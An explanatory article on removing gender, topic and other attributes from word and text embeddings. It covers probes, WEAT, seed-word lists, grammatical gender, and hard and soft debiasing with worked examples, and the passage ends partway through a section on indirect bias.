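# Removing topic, gender and other attributes from word and text embeddings: methods, checks and costs

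## What embeddings record and why people remove part of it

In natural language processing, an embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a word, sentence or document. A program learns these numbers from text, and items with similar meanings end up with similar numbers. Search engines, classifiers and clustering tools can then work on the vectors instead of the words. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks.

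Embeddings record more than meaning. A classifier can usually guess an applicant's gender from the vector of their CV, and it can tell whether a political text is a tweet or a bill from the text's vector. Concept erasure changes embeddings so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them. The attribute may still survive in a form that the method missed, and other information may be lost along with it.

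### How a program learns an embedding

The oldest way to turn words into numbers requires no learning. It gives every word in the vocabulary its own position and represents the word as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that position, as described in *From Symbols to Embeddings*, a survey of text representation in computational social science (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021). "King" is then as far from "queen" as it is from "cabbage". Learned embeddings replace the long row with a short one, typically a few hundred numbers, and put related words near each other. Because nobody can say what any single number in an embedding means, as Chen and colleagues point out, gender can't be removed by simply deleting a column.

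Learning word embeddings relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, applies this idea by training a model on a prediction task. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (Matsui and Ferrara, 2022) calls the task a "fake" problem because people want the numbers the model learns in order to make the predictions, rather than the predictions themselves.

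Their example has a text containing the words "the bad away. The rope used to bring". With "rope" as the target and a window of three words on either side, the context is "bad", "away", "the", "used", "to" and "bring". The most popular version of word2vec keeps one vector for each target word and one for each context word. It combines the two into a single score, the dot product, and squeezes that score into a probability that the pair really occurred:

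P(pair occurred) = σ(v_word · v_context), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Training raises this probability for pairs from the text and lowers it for pairs whose context word the program picked at random. Eventually, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "midwife" have similar vectors because both often appear near "patient" and "ward". If "nurse" also appears near "she" more often than "surgeon" does, its vector reflects that too. The training objective does not distinguish facts about nursing from the habits of people who write about nurses.

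Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "club" has the same vector in "golf club" and "club sandwich". A text embedding represents a whole sentence or document. The crudest method averages the static vectors of the words in the text. Modern encoders use a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for each word based on the words around it, and then pool these vectors into one for the whole passage. Many encoders are trained further on pairs of texts that belong together, which moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

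In that last round, the training batches often come from a single source, as Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. The model then rarely has to place a tweet near a bill on the same subject, so texts from different sources can end up in different regions of the space.

### The geometry, in small numbers

Two or three numbers per vector are enough to show the arithmetic.

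The **dot product** multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so both of these vectors have length 5.

**Cosine similarity** is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, here 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and is 0 for vectors at right angles. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

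A **direction** is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with an embedding gives the embedding's position along that direction. For example, the embedding (2, 1) has position 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2. Attributes often line up roughly with a direction. The best-known case is a direction in static word embeddings that separates "he" from "she".

A **subspace** is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few directions. For example, the three-number vectors of the form (x, y, 0) make up a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. The vector (2, 5, 7) splits into (2, 5, 0), which lies in the plane, and (0, 0, 7), which is at right angles to it. An attribute with two values needs only one direction, but an attribute with many values may need a subspace. Telling four languages apart, for instance, can take up to three directions.

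**Covariance** measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each item's deviations from the two averages, then averaging the products. Suppose two tweets have the embeddings (4, 3) and (2, 1), two bills have (1, 3) and (1, 1), and a label marks tweets as 1 and bills as 0. The first number in the embedding has a covariance of 0.5 with the label because it is higher on average for tweets. The second has a covariance of 0 because it takes the values 3 and 1 in both groups, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Several removal methods look for the directions whose covariance with the attribute is not zero.

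### What a single vector holds

Researchers test whether embeddings contain an attribute by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embeddings. They keep the embeddings fixed, train the probe on some of the texts and test it on the others. The simplest and most common probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding and makes its prediction based on whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

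Embeddings record a text's source and language very clearly. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran linear probes on unprocessed vectors from E5-small, a small multilingual encoder. They used six collections of documents, including news articles in four languages, Swiss court summaries in three, and US Supreme Court case summaries from three publishers. The probes achieved AUCs of 0.999 to 1.000. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the attribute above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In a projection of paired German and French court summaries, Fan and colleagues found that the single direction along which the embeddings vary most separates the two languages almost exactly.

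The information an embedding records can also interfere with search. When Kiepura and colleagues used Swiss court summaries to search for the same case in another language, the right document was among the ten nearest only 49% of the time.

Embeddings record style more weakly. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) conclude from *STEB*, a benchmark of 96 datasets for style, that general-purpose semantic embeddings consistently fail at stylistic tasks, and specialised style models do beat them. But the semantic embeddings still contain some information about style that someone might want to remove. In the probing part of the benchmark, a linear classifier places a text in one of five equally common bands for some countable feature of its language, so a guess would be right 20% of the time. On embeddings from two widely used semantic models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5-large-v2, the probes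 were right 46% and 49% of the time, against 58% for the best style model.

Embeddings also seem to record an author's style. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used 96 retellings of one Paris bus journey, had three language models rewrite each in the manner of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and compared the results with excerpts from the real authors. Across thirteen embedding models, the authors' stylistic features were reflected in how widely the vectors scattered, even after the rewriting. This evidence is weaker than a probe's because it consists of correlations, computed after reducing the vectors to two dimensions. Each real author's excerpts also come from a single book, so setting and characters may account for some of the clustering.

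Text embeddings contain gender associations too. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) examined nine commercial and open models and found that all of them associate certain professions with gendered terms, some much more strongly than others. The results could change depending on the exact words used in the test.

### Two reasons to take something out

People who remove information from embeddings mostly have one of two purposes, and the two call for different standards of success.

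Removal for fairness targets a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race that should not affect a decision. If a company trains a CV screener on past hiring scores that favoured men, and the embeddings contain gender, the screener can learn to favour men. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, recall that Amazon dropped a recruiting model that had learned from mostly male hires to mark down CVs with terms associated with women. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their makers to mitigate bias.

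Editing the text removes only some of the gender information from its embedding. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys worked with 24,000 synthetic applications, half from men and half from women, and trained a small neural network to predict gender from a biography's embedding together with structured fields such as education and experience. With the original biographies, the network was right 97% to 99.5% of the time, depending on which of nine embedding models was used. With names, pronouns and titles removed, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time. Word choice was enough to predict gender, even when the embedding was a plain average of static fastText vectors. The highest figure came from OpenAI's larger embedding model, which suggests that a better encoder will not solve the problem.

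The social scientist's purpose concerns a confounder, a feature such as source, topic or language that distorts a comparison. She may pool senators' tweets with summaries of bills in order to see which subjects come up in both, and get clusters that mostly sort tweets from bills. Fan and colleagues explain the problem by writing an embedding as a sum:

x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + ε

Here z is the content she cares about, c the recorded confounders, u the unrecorded ones, and ε noise. Each matrix B maps one of these to its contribution to the vector. The dot product of two such sums multiplies every part of one by every part of the other, but she wants only the product of content with content.

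A made-up example with two numbers per text shows how a text's source can distort similarity. The first number represents the subject, +1 for immigration and −1 for farming, and the second represents the source, +2 for a tweet and −2 for a bill. A tweet on immigration is then (1, 2), a bill on immigration is (1, −2), and a tweet on farming is (−1, 2). The dot product of the two immigration texts is 1 − 4 = −3, while that of the two tweets is −1 + 4 = 3. The two tweets therefore count as more similar than the two immigration texts, even though they are on different subjects. Here one could drop the second number without losing any information about the subject. In real embeddings, source and subject can overlap, since senators may well tweet about things they rarely legislate on, so removing the source could also remove some information about the subject.

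What counts as a confounder depends on the study. A researcher who wants to place politicians by ideology may need to remove topic, because otherwise two speeches on farming will have similar embeddings whoever gave them, but topic has to stay if the aim is to map what a parliament discusses.

What counts as successful removal depends on how the embeddings will be used. The company has to worry about anything a later classifier might pick up, including patterns that no linear probe would find. The social scientist only needs distances that are no longer dominated by source, and some leftover trace may do her no harm. In experiments by Kiepura and colleagues, search across languages and sources improved a great deal even in cases where a probe could still recover the language or source, but that remaining information would still be a problem for the company.

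Some social scientists want nothing removed, because the gender associations are their data. Matsui and Ferrara describe a line of research in which researchers train embeddings on a particular body of text to measure the stereotypes in it.

### WEAT, a measure of association

The standard tool for such measurements is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure people's unconscious associations. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

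s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

To compute a p-value, the test reshuffles the words between X and Y and counts how often a random split gives a bigger gap than the original split.

Caliskan and colleagues applied this method to GloVe vectors trained on ordinary web text and reproduced a range of biases known from the human test. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects, some concerned race and gender, and some matched facts, such as the share of women in various occupations. The model had learned all of these solely from which words appear near each other. This result is a large part of why people began to treat embeddings as something to clean.

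As a check on removal, though, WEAT can miss a reduction in bias, because its effect size d divides the gap between average scores by their standard deviation. If two flowers score 0.3 and 0.1 and two insects score −0.1 and −0.3, the gap is 0.4 and d is about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten shrinks the gap to 0.04 but leaves d at 1.8, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst raised this objection in 2019, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also credits Ethayarajh and colleagues with a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

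A single d can also hide which words are responsible for it. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, re-examined two of the original tests. Musical instruments against weapons gives d = 1.53, and the instruments lie closer to the pleasant words and the weapons closer to the unpleasant ones, as expected. Young people's names against old people's names gives d = 1.21, but both sets of names lie closer to the pleasant words. *ML-EAT* also cites work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others in which WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in applications such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. So someone who removes an attribute for fairness can't infer much from a low score about what a CV screener will do.

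### The order of the work

The user first decides which attribute to remove and what must be kept. The user can then remove the attribute with a projection, a linear map that deletes certain directions and keeps the rest. Other options are spectral filtering, which chooses the directions by decomposing a covariance matrix, and adversarial training, in which one network learns new embeddings while a second tries to recover the attribute from them. Next, the user trains new probes on the altered vectors to check for leakage, the information about the attribute that can still be recovered. The user then runs the downstream task, and preferably a few unrelated ones, to see what else was lost. An employer also needs to test whether the screener's decisions have become any fairer.

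## Choosing what to remove and what must stay

"Gender" is too vague to specify what to remove. The vector for "queen" encodes gender because a queen is a woman by definition, whereas the vector for "nurse" encodes it only because of a stereotype, which can change with time and place.

Whether to remove definitional gender, gender stereotypes or both depends on the use. A CV screener needs neither. A translation program needs definitional gender to choose a pronoun for "my mother", so only the stereotypes should go in that case.

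With static word embeddings, a user can choose by hand which words keep their gender information. Some early debiasing methods did this, altering words like "nurse" and leaving words like "mother" unchanged. A text embedding represents the whole of "the nurse phoned her mother" as one vector, so a user can't treat its words separately. A method can then remove the stereotype that nurses are women, while keeping the information that a mother is female, only if the two lie along different directions.

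### How far models mix definition and stereotype

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) measures how far two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, separate gender that is part of a word's definition from gender stereotypes. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 91,490 short prompts with the last word missing, and the study used 6,992 of them. "The sister is nice, isn't" tests the model on the definition of "sister", while "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests for a stereotype. Other prompts start from a pronoun, a first name or an adjective such as "nurturing", or ask directly for the person's gender.

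They first looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task without the rest of the network. In Llama, the circuit for guessing gender from a stereotyped word fully reproduced the model's performance at guessing gender from a pronoun. The circuits were too small to overlap merely because each covered most of the network. Even one with 100,000 connections would be under 7% of the model.

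Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to its stereotyped guesses about gender. They compared the probability of the expected answer with the probabilities of the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The table gives the expected answer's share, in percent.

| Neurons switched off in Llama | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
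|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| Top 50 for stereotyped guesses | 47.0 | 79.9 |
| 50 at random | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| Top 50 that mattered only for stereotypes | 68.0 | 91.8 |

Switching off the top 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes but also made the model worse at handling words like "sister". Before the change, Llama ranked the right answer first on every factual prompt. Afterwards it ranked the wrong gender first on 5.5% of them and a neutral word first on another 5%. The last row of the table shows that switching off the neurons tied only to stereotypes had almost no effect on the stereotypes, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove them and nothing else.

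Olmo did worse in a variant that set the neurons to their average activation instead of zero. The expected answer's share fell from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotyped prompts, but it fell further on factual ones, from 90.1% to 57.5%. Testing only stereotyped prompts would have missed the larger drop and made the variant look successful.

This evidence comes from neurons in two fairly small English language models. Deleting a direction from an embedding is a different operation, and it might separate the two kinds of gender better or worse. Where to draw the line between them is also partly a choice. Veloso and Schütze count first names as factual, while admitting that this can be inaccurate, and their list of stereotyped adjectives includes "feminine" and "masculine", which many people would call factual. Anyone who removes gender has to make the same decisions, and should test the words meant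 to stay the same as well as those meant to change.

### When the stereotype is the data

A researcher who wants to measure stereotypes must leave them in. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used word embeddings to study how people understood social class in the twentieth century. To find a direction for affluence, they took pairs of opposites such as rich–poor and priceless–worthless, subtracted the second vector in each pair from the first, and averaged the differences:

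a = (1/n) Σ (p_i − q_i)

The cosine between a word's vector and the poor-to-rich axis *a* measures where the word falls on that axis. "Golf" and "tennis" fall toward the rich end, while "boxing" and "camping" fall toward the poor end.

The arithmetic that reads a direction is also most of the arithmetic that deletes it. For an embedding x and a direction g of length one:

reading: x · g
deleting: x − (x · g) g

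The embedding (2, 1) has position 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction leaves (2, 1) − 2×(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose position along it is 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0. Every other word's position would also become zero, so the sociologist could no longer compare words along that direction.

To check the readings against people's judgments, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 things, from steak to jazz, on scales for class, gender and race. Positions in embeddings trained on Google News correlated with the ratings at 0.88 for gender, 0.75 for race and 0.58 for class. They also trained a separate embedding on books from each decade. Education was only weakly associated with affluence in 1900, but by the end of the century it was closer to affluence than any of the other five dimensions they compared, including status and cultivated taste.

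Removing gender first would have changed these class measurements too. In the books of the 1900s, "perfume" and "jewels" were among the ten nouns that scored highest on affluence, and both were also strongly feminine. The affluence and gender directions were not quite at right angles, so removing either would have shifted words along the other.

### Is a stereotype an error?

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that embeddings contain harmful stereotypes only because they accurately reflect a culture full of them, and that people who study culture therefore rarely want to "de-bias" an embedding. Some evidence supports the accuracy claim. Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019), in *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, tracked occupations in speeches to the US Congress and found that their positions on a gender dimension correlated well with the shares of men and women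 in those jobs.

The argument for treating stereotypes as errors rests on what can happen when someone uses the vectors. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) describes the worry that stereotypes in embeddings will affect practical systems, such as those that decide who sees a job advertisement. The argument applies even when a stereotype is accurate. Most nurses in a body of text may be women, but that is no reason to rank a male applicant for a nursing job lower.

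Most of this disagreement goes away once we know the use, since the sociologist can keep the original vectors and the employer can alter a copy. The disagreement is harder to settle for embeddings published for general use. Users cannot recover a deleted direction from the altered vectors, so there is good reason to publish the originals and leave removal to users, although some users will never do it.

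"Accurate" also needs qualifying, because embeddings trained on Google's digitised books correlated with people's ratings on race at only 0.27. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that the people who wrote those books are closer to a literary elite than to the general public. An embedding's stereotypes reflect the particular texts it was trained on, and are sometimes a poor guide to anything else.

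### Removing grammar in order to see stereotypes

In languages such as Spanish and German, even a researcher who only wants to measure stereotypes has to remove grammatical gender first. Nouns in these languages have a gender whether or not they refer to people, and the articles and adjectives around them have to agree with it. Because masculine nouns appear with the same forms of these words, their embeddings end up near those of other masculine words, including words for men.

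In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) compared this effect with the stereotype that associates men with careers and women with family. They trained word2vec ten times per language on the same 5,700 film and television subtitle documents in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, and applied WEAT. The stereotype's effect size d was 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch, neither of which divides nouns into masculine and feminine. It was 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, but neither result was statistically significant.

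They also tested whether male words lay closer to masculine objects and female words to feminine ones, using objects whose grammatical gender differs between German and Spanish. In both languages d was 1.9, close to the maximum. The sun, for example, is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, so nothing about the sun itself can explain both results.

Whether the career stereotype showed up could depend on the grammatical gender of the nouns in the test. With only masculine nouns, it disappeared in both German and Spanish. With only feminine nouns, WEAT's raw test statistic (the gap between the summed scores) was 0.80 in German and 0.19 in Spanish.

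To remove grammatical gender, McCurdy and Serbetçi lemmatised the text before training, replacing each word with its dictionary form so that articles and adjectives no longer showed gender. The raw statistic for grammatical gender fell from 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish to below 0.2. But the career stereotype also shrank in English, which has no grammatical gender to remove, probably because lemmatising turned "she" into "he" and so deleted some of the evidence the researchers wanted to measure.

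Other researchers have tried to be more selective:

- **Correcting the measuring direction.** Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, leave the embeddings alone. They estimate one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, then subtract from the second whatever it shares with the first: d_s = d − (d · g) g, where g is the grammatical direction. A noun that differs from others only in its grammar then reads zero on d_s.
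- **Altering finished embeddings.** Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, train a classifier to recognise grammatical gender from 6,000 labelled nouns, project out the direction it uses, and repeat. Some grammatical signal remains afterwards.
- **Changing the context words during training.** Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that the debiasing methods of the time failed to remove grammatical gender. Neutralising the gender of the surrounding words worked, and improved the embeddings in general, but it took careful use of a program that analyses word forms in the language concerned.
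- **Balancing the test.** *AraWEAT* (2020), a set of bias tests for Arabic, removes nothing and includes both the masculine and the feminine word for "engineer". This can't help with a noun like "water", which has only one form.

Researchers who remove grammatical gender assume that it is noise, but psychologists have argued about that for years. McCurdy and Serbetçi cite experiments by Boroditsky and others in which German and Spanish speakers seemed to think of objects as more male or female depending on the noun's gender. They also cite a later attempt that failed to replicate one of these experiments. If the effect is real, removing grammatical gender also removes a small amount of cultural information from the embeddings.

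### Words, labels or topics

After choosing a target, the user must describe it in a form a program can use. There are three common ways to do this.

A list of seed word pairs, such as he–she and man–woman, needs no labelled data and gives a direction immediately. It suits static word embeddings and attributes with obvious opposites, but is much less useful for a target like "published by this court", which has no opposite words.

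Labels on documents or words suit text embeddings better. The removal method finds whatever in the vectors correlates with the label, so the user doesn't have to guess which words carry the difference. But it also removes other attributes correlated with the label, such as subject matter when documents are labeled by source.

Documents often have no subject labels, so a researcher may estimate their subject matter with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together (topics) and describes each document as a mixture of them, say 70% health, 20% taxes and 10% defence. These proportions can serve as the target for removal. Because they add up to 100%, k topics give at most k − 1 independent quantities to remove. The proportions keep more detail than a single label per document, but they are estimates, and the researcher has to choose the number of topics. Topics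 can also reflect more than subject matter. If one party says "tax relief" where another says "tax cuts", the model may put the phrases in different topics, and removing topic would then remove some of the ideology the researcher hoped to keep.

### How far to trust a list of seed words

Antoniak and Mimno found that seed lists, which look like the simplest of these options, are unreliable. They collected 178 lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias and tested them on embeddings trained on news, Wikipedia and book reviews.

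In one test, an imagined scholar asks whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography do. The test used six lists of female words from five earlier papers and measured how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists roughly agreed for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so some showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none.

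Part of the problem is the words researchers chose for the lists. One of the six "female" lists contained "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are stereotypes rather than definitions. A list for domestic work included "mom", so using it to test whether women are associated with domestic work would be partly circular. Lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans both contained Harris and Robinson, and the two lists were almost indistinguishable in the embeddings.

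Antoniak and Mimno studied word lists used for measurement, but a bad word list does at least as much harm when someone deletes the direction it defines. For instance, Kozlowski and colleagues warn that a direction built from "black" and "white" will pick up colour as well as race. Deleting that direction would damage the embeddings of paint-related words.

How the words are paired can also matter, but the evidence seems contradictory. Kozlowski and colleagues found that pairing "rich" with "impoverished" instead of "poor" made very little difference. Antoniak and Mimno got a much less clear gender direction when they shuffled the standard gender pairs. For social class, however, shuffling produced a direction that accounted for more of the variation than the deliberate pairs did.

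This is probably because the two teams calculated the direction differently. Suppose "he" is (1, 1), "she" is (−1, 1), "man" is (1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, −1). The differences he − she and man − woman are both (2, 0). If the pairs are shuffled, he − woman is (2, 2) and man − she is (2, −2). Their average is still (2, 0), so averaging, the method Kozlowski and colleagues used, gives the same direction. Antoniak and Mimno tested principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the individual differences vary most. With the proper pairs that is clearly the first axis, but with the shuffled pairs the differences spread equally along both axes, so no single direction is best. Pairing therefore matters less when the differences are averaged, but the choice of words still matters.

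Hurtado Bodell and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the number of seed words, which they varied from 2 to 276. Their method reserves one number in every vector for gender before training. During training, it pushes that number towards +1 for seed words like "man" and towards −1 for seed words like "woman", and learns the number for other words from the text. They measured accuracy by whether held-out names and gendered words landed on the correct side of zero.

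In principle, one could then remove gender simply by deleting the reserved number. But in the speeches to Congress, using that number alone misclassified ambiguous names such as Madison (also a founding father) and Jordan (also a country), while the full vectors classified them correctly. The other numbers evidently held some of the gender information, which would remain after deleting the reserved one.

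## Removing a direction defined by word pairs

The earliest methods for removing gender from embeddings delete a direction defined by a short list of word pairs such as he–she. Newer methods have largely replaced this approach, but they use much of the same mathematics.

Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, deleted two directions, he − she and man − woman, from every word vector in a word2vec model trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. Schmidt wanted to see what the language of the reviews would look like without gender. "Guy" had been the 1,826th closest word to "she" and became roughly the sixth. The closest word to "bossy" had been "pushy", but after the deletion "arrogant" and "cocky" were fairly close too.

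The best-known version came a year later, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016). Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues wanted to remove stereotypes but keep the gender of words like "queen". They worked mainly with 26,377 common words from a word2vec embedding of Google News, which has 300 numbers per word, and scaled every vector to length one.

### From ten pairs to one direction

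A single pair gives a noisy direction. "Man" can also mean people in general, or appear in "oh man!", so man − woman contains more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, then predicted each word's gender from whichever word in a pair was closer to it. The predictions were correct for 92% of the words using she–he and 75% using Mary–John.

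Each pair gives a difference vector d_i. The gender direction g is the direction of length one that best fits all ten differences:

g = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (d_i · u)²

The direction is the top principal component of the differences between the paired words' vectors. The differences were not parallel, but this component accounted for most of the variation in them.

Standard software for principal component analysis can miss the gender direction, because it first subtracts the average difference, which is mostly gender. Given the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), it would subtract (2, 0), leaving (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), and return the second axis instead of the first. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each pair's own midpoint from its two words. A pair with difference d then contributes d/2 and −d/2, which average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing.

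The method also assumes that gender bias lies along straight directions. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this assumption with versions of the method that can remove curved patterns, and these did no better than the original on several tests of bias. The result supports the assumption, but because every version learned gender from word pairs, it doesn't show that a few pairs capture everything about gender.

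### Direct bias

With a gender direction in hand, one can measure how far words that should be neutral lie along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this direct bias and average it over a set N of neutral words:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c controls how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the measure is the average absolute cosine, and at c = 0 any overlap with g counts in full, however small.

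For 327 occupations, direct bias at c = 1 was 0.08. A random vector of 300 numbers has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any fixed direction, so the typical occupation had only a small gender component. Positions along she − he still correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male one.

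### Neutralising, equalising and softening

Hard debiasing has two steps. **Neutralising** applies to words such as "nurse" that should have no gender. It deletes the gender component, w_B = (w · g) g, and scales what remains back to length one:

new w = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

This makes the word's position along g exactly zero, but "babysit" may still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words may differ in other directions.

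**Equalising** takes care of that by altering the gendered pairs themselves. Let μ be the average of the two vectors in a pair, μ_B the part of it along g, and ν = μ − μ_B the rest. Then each word in the pair becomes:

new w = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

Both words get the same ν, so they now differ only in their gender component. The second term puts these components at equal distances on opposite sides of zero and restores each vector to length one. Subtracting μ_B matters because both words in a pair can start on the same side. "Male" and "female", for example, both lay on the female side of g, and without the subtraction they would have ended up with identical vectors.

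After both steps, every neutralised word is equally close to both words in an equalised pair. This is because the two words differ only along g, and the neutralised word has no component along g, so its dot product with their difference is zero.

Equalising also removes real differences in meaning. Suppose the first number in each vector represents gender (male positive), the second childcare and the third exemptions from rules. Let "grandfather" be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "grandmother" (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Their average is (0, 0.4, 0.4), so equalising turns them into (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4).

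| Dot product with | grandmother, before | grandfather, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| exempt (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The embedding loses the stereotype about babysitting, but it also loses the sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which means to exempt existing cases from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues give this example, noting that a language model should assign the phrase a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation".

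For such cases they offer **soft debiasing**, which looks for a single matrix T to apply to every word. T should change the dot products between words as little as possible while shrinking the gender component of neutral words:

minimise ‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N holds the neutral ones, B is the gender direction, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. At λ = 0.2, the value used in the paper, some of the gender component can remain. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing in the paper's tests.

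### A guarantee about the training text

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that deletion can do more than equalize distances. Under strict conditions, it can give the vectors that models such as word2vec and GloVe would have learned from text without gender bias. The embedding has to reproduce the word statistics of its training text perfectly, which real embeddings do only roughly. The user also has to delete the directions of all the pairs, without first scaling the vectors to length one. Hard debiasing as published scales the vectors first and deletes only the top component.

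Even then, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Deleting the man − woman direction makes a word neutral between "man" and "woman", but the word may still lean towards "policeman" or "policewoman" if that pair differs in another direction.

Deleting several pairs' directions one after another, as Schmidt's code did, is exact only if the directions are at right angles. For example, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), deleting the first from the embedding (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Deleting the second then gives (−0.48, 0.64), which again has a component along the first. The remedy is to replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace, which principal components provide automatically.

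### What the crowd ratings measured

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested hard debiasing by generating analogies. Their program looked for pairs of words x and y whose difference points the same way as she − he:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the 150 best-scoring pairs. The share of pairs that most workers called stereotypes fell from 19% before debiasing, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, to 6% afterwards. In the published list, 29 pairs have at least six votes before debiasing and 9 after. Including pairs with five votes raises these counts to 38 and 13, so the number drops with either cutoff.

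But much of the drop follows from how the pairs are scored. After hard debiasing, she − he lies entirely along g, while the difference between two neutralised words has no component along g. Any pair of neutralised words therefore scores zero, so nurse–surgeon can't appear on the list, however stereotyped the two vectors still are in other respects. The stereotypes on the second list involve words the method treats as gendered, such as hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer. The ratings confirm that the deletion worked as designed, but they are weak evidence about whether stereotypes remain among the neutral words.

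The analogy in the title depends on a restriction in the standard program that produced it. The program computes programmer − man + woman and returns the nearest word that is not in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The formula for generating pairs is also sensitive to its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it gave "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but doubt that analogies are a good way to find them.

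### Indirect bias

Two neutral words can also be similar to each other partly because of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. They measure it as the share of the similarity between w and v that disappears when both words are neutralised:

β(w, v) = (w · v − w' · v') / (w · v)

Here w' and v' are the neutralised vectors, scaled back to length one.

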